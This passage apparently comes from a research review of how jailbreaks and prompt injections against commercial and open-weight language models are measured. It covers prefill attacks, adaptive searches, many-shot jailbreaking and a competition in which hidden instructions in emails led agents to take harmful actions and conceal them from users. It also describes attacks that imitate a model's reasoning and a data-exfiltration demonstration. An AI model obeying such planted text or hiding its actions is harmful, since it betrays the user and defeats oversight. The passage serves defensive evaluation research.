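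The prefill tests of consistency training and J-Anchor used prefills written in advance, rather than searching for ones that worked against the defended model. J-Anchor's tests used one fixed opening and a set of 500-token answers written by another model. The near-zero rates for both defences therefore don't establish a limit on what an attacker could do.

Fail-closed training and the retest of recovery training faced a harder test, since GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all searched again on each trained model. But the searches kept their standard goals. GCG still searched for an agreeable opening, although Huang, Shah and colleagues had found that a goal that also accounts for the refusal signal can do far better. The prefills in this paper were also fixed. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also withstood GCG searches adapted to it.

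In Qwen2.5 14B, how well recovery training seemed to work depended on the attack used to test it. FlipAttack, which follows a fixed recipe, fell from 61% success to 0% after the training, and AutoDAN, which ran a new search, fell from 19% to 0%. GCG also ran new searches, but it still succeeded on 43% of requests, almost as many as before. Because AutoDAN searched again too and failed, adaptation can't be the only reason GCG kept working. Anyone who had tested the model with only FlipAttack and AutoDAN would have concluded that recovery training had solved the problem.

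## What has been observed in deployed systems

A commercial service combines a model with other parts users can't see. If someone adds text to a request and the service refuses, the refusal may come from the model, from standing instructions the company placed before the request, or from a separate program that checks inputs or outputs. Experiments on open-weight models avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter controls everything around the model.

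### What surrounds the model

Companies put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's prompt, and they edit these instructions to fix faults in the model. In its system card (a report on the tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat application, and planned to address the problem in training for later releases. Developers who use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they may still encounter the problem.

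Filters can hide a model's behaviour too. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When the service declines a request, it returns a refusal code and names the policy area, and a developer can have another model answer instead. A tester who looks only at the final text, without recording the refusal code, may credit one model with an answer that a different model wrote.

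Figures in the 2025 Claude 4 system card, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, indicate roughly how much these outer layers contribute. Anthropic tested models operating a computer against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works.

| Model | Attacks prevented without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
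| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |

The safeguards stopped more than half of the attacks that got past each model. Someone who could test only the complete system would have credited the model with that protection. Sonnet 3.7 did best without safeguards and Opus 4 did best with them, but the differences between models are small enough to be due to chance if each figure comes from the roughly 600 scenarios in Anthropic's evaluation set.

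According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. According to its list of changes, the revised system card describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, and Mowshowitz reports that users can now see when this happens. If the original policy had stayed in place, experimenters might have mistaken the effect of text Anthropic added for the effect of their own.

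Even a careful experiment can become impossible to repeat. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April, and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues had tested with long prefills, for retirement in June. The API also rejects changes to the settings for picking tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so outsiders can't run tests that vary them.

### The tests of 2024

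Before most of these restrictions were introduced, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested commercial and open-weight models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They reported success rates of 100%, as judged by GPT-4, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, every Claude model they tried and several open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

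The experimenters adapted their methods to each model and could restart failed searches. The rates therefore show that a persistent tester could get past these models' refusals, but not how often one attempt would succeed or whether a single added text worked on every request. Some of the Claude results relied on prefill, which Anthropic's newer models reject. The commercial models are now at least two years old, so these results describe past systems.

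### The withdrawal of prefill

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill as a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role play.

Anthropic withdrew prefill, which let developers write the start of the model's reply, with the Claude 4.6 models in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers can still write assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, and older models still accept prefills. But of the sixteen models the guide names as current, only Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than the 4.6 generation. When Anthropic launched its successor, Haiku 5.5, in October 2026, the company warned that code using prefill can fail.

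The reason given in the guide is that models have become capable enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses of prefill no longer need it. The guide doesn't mention safety as a motive. The change does close a known route to harmful answers, but that alone doesn't show why Anthropic made it. The guide lists a replacement for each common use:

| What developers used prefill for | What Anthropic recommends instead |
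|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON, or a label from a fixed list | A feature that holds the answer to a set structure, or a tool that accepts only the listed labels |
| Skipping an introduction | A direct instruction in the system prompt |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to go on |
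| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or context supplied through tools |

Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* is briefer and simply tells developers to use system prompt instructions.

Apart from the features that enforce a structure, these replacements mostly turn a prefill into a prompt prefix or suffix. When a developer prefilled half an answer, the model had to continue from the middle. When the same text is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and has another chance to decline. That could matter a great deal for harmful text, because Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always refused once Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker for a new assistant turn. The rate may differ for text in a user's message, since their harmful text was in the assistant's turn.

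The change also broke software. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports silent failures and malformed requests when a conversation ended with an assistant message. Agno, a tool for building AI agents, now adds a user message to the end of such conversations. This fix is sensible for ordinary use but could mislead researchers. A prefill experiment run through such a tool would return answers without an error, but a low success rate would not be evidence about prefill, because the model would be replying to the added message instead of continuing the supplied words.

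### Other providers

Anthropic's restriction also affects people who use Claude through other companies' products. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted an error message in the Google developer forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. According to the message, the model didn't support prefill and the conversation had to end with a user message.

A second thread, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, describes a file-creation feature that failed with Claude and worked when the user switched to Gemini, Google's own model. This is weak evidence about Gemini because the software may have built a different request for it. Even if Gemini received the same request, it may have started a new reply instead of continuing the partial one. A user's bug report also can't establish Google's policy.

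Withdrawing prefill has much less effect with open-weight models. A company that hosts one can refuse prefills on its own service, but anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. The high success rates that Struppek and colleagues measured on open-weight models therefore remain relevant even if hosts refuse prefills.

### What system cards report about prefill

A developer can test prefill on its own models even when customers can't use it. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported that prefill attacks sometimes elicited harmful behaviour. An internal evaluation found the weakness "quite serious" in an early version of the model. Targeted training or other mitigations reduced it, but it remained slightly worse than in earlier models. The discussion gives no success rate, so readers can't tell how large the problem or the improvement was.

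Anthropic also used prefill in its audits. An automated agent played the user and could write the opening of the tested model's answer, sometimes including its reasoning. Anthropic tried several models in this role but most often used one trained only to be helpful, because other models wouldn't readily write harmful material into a prefill. A judge then scored the conversations, and on one scale it distinguished concerning acts that a model took unprompted from those that appeared only after a prefill or similar pressure. This distinction is useful because a model that continues harmful text supplied by someone else may never write such text on its own.

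The same card describes a related weakness that doesn't need a prefill on the last turn. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker supplies a long invented conversation in which the assistant repeatedly behaves harmfully, then makes a new request. On one evaluation, Claude Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice, almost the same rate as earlier models. In the mixture theory, each invented exchange is further evidence for the badly behaved component. Anthropic's current models still accept assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so withdrawing prefill doesn't by itself prevent such prompts, though this doesn't show that they work on those models.

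A more recent system card, for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but regressed slightly on a few, including susceptibility to prefill. This regression matters little to customers, who can't prefill either model. But it shows that a developer's newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to prefill, which would be hard for outsiders to discover now that the API rejects prefills.

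### A public competition on inserted text

The largest body of evidence on commercial models concerns text placed in the material a model reads while doing a task, rather than directly before or after the user's prompt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

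The models worked as agents that could use tools to act for a user. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of something the agent read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. The inserted text could take almost any form and stood among other material, so these results concern inserted text in general, not just prefixes and suffixes. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

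In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The success rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

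These rates divide successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submitted attempts. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%).

The two figures for Opus 4.5 suggest that its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 324 attempts would be 1 − 0.995³²⁴, or about 80%, and attackers would have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They succeeded in fewer than half that many. Participants chose which scenarios to attack and reused attacks that worked, which probably explains part of the difference,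 but some scenarios may also have been much harder than others.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They argue that their attackers had an advantage because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may have more time or better methods, and successes against every model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts. The settings also differed from normal use, since ten of the 13 models ran with their reasoning switched off. In a later test on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

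### Attacks on strong models worked on weak ones

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

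Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection alone could produce much of the asymmetry, in which attacks transfer more readily from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. Suppose that every attack has a strength and works on any model with a lower threshold. If Qwen's threshold is 2 and Opus's is 8, every attack that beats Opus also beats Qwen, but an attack with a strength of 3 beats only Qwen. The asymmetry would follow even if all attacks exploited the same weakness to different degrees. Eddoubi and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in text that transferred from Llama 2 to Vicuna but not from Vicuna to Llama 2.

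A single scale of strength doesn't fully explain the results, because attacks that broke Opus sometimes failed on weaker models. Chance explains some of these failures, since many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken. The choice of scenarios, however, could make the Opus attacks seem to transfer unusually well, because they came from a minority of scenarios that may have been easy on every model. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenarios would remove this problem.

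One group of 63 attacks from a single participant, which differed only slightly in wording, presented the conversation as a simulation and succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks were the closest thing in the competition to a fixed added text that is both universal and transferable.

The most successful of the 27 types of attack imitated the model's own reasoning. An attacker who controls only an email can't prefill the model's response, but can include text in the email that looks like the model's earlier reasoning. These attempts succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% overall, a small advantage that may not carry over to models that generate their own reasoning.

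The competition's models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the rerun, failed to resist 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

Finished products can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. VentureBeat describes a demonstration in which the firm PromptArmor attacked Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on a user's files. PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that looked like a harmless add-on, and the agent sent confidential data out through an Anthropic address that the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition. A single demonstration can't give a success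 rate, but here the damage depended as much on what the product let the agent do as on how the model responded to the text.
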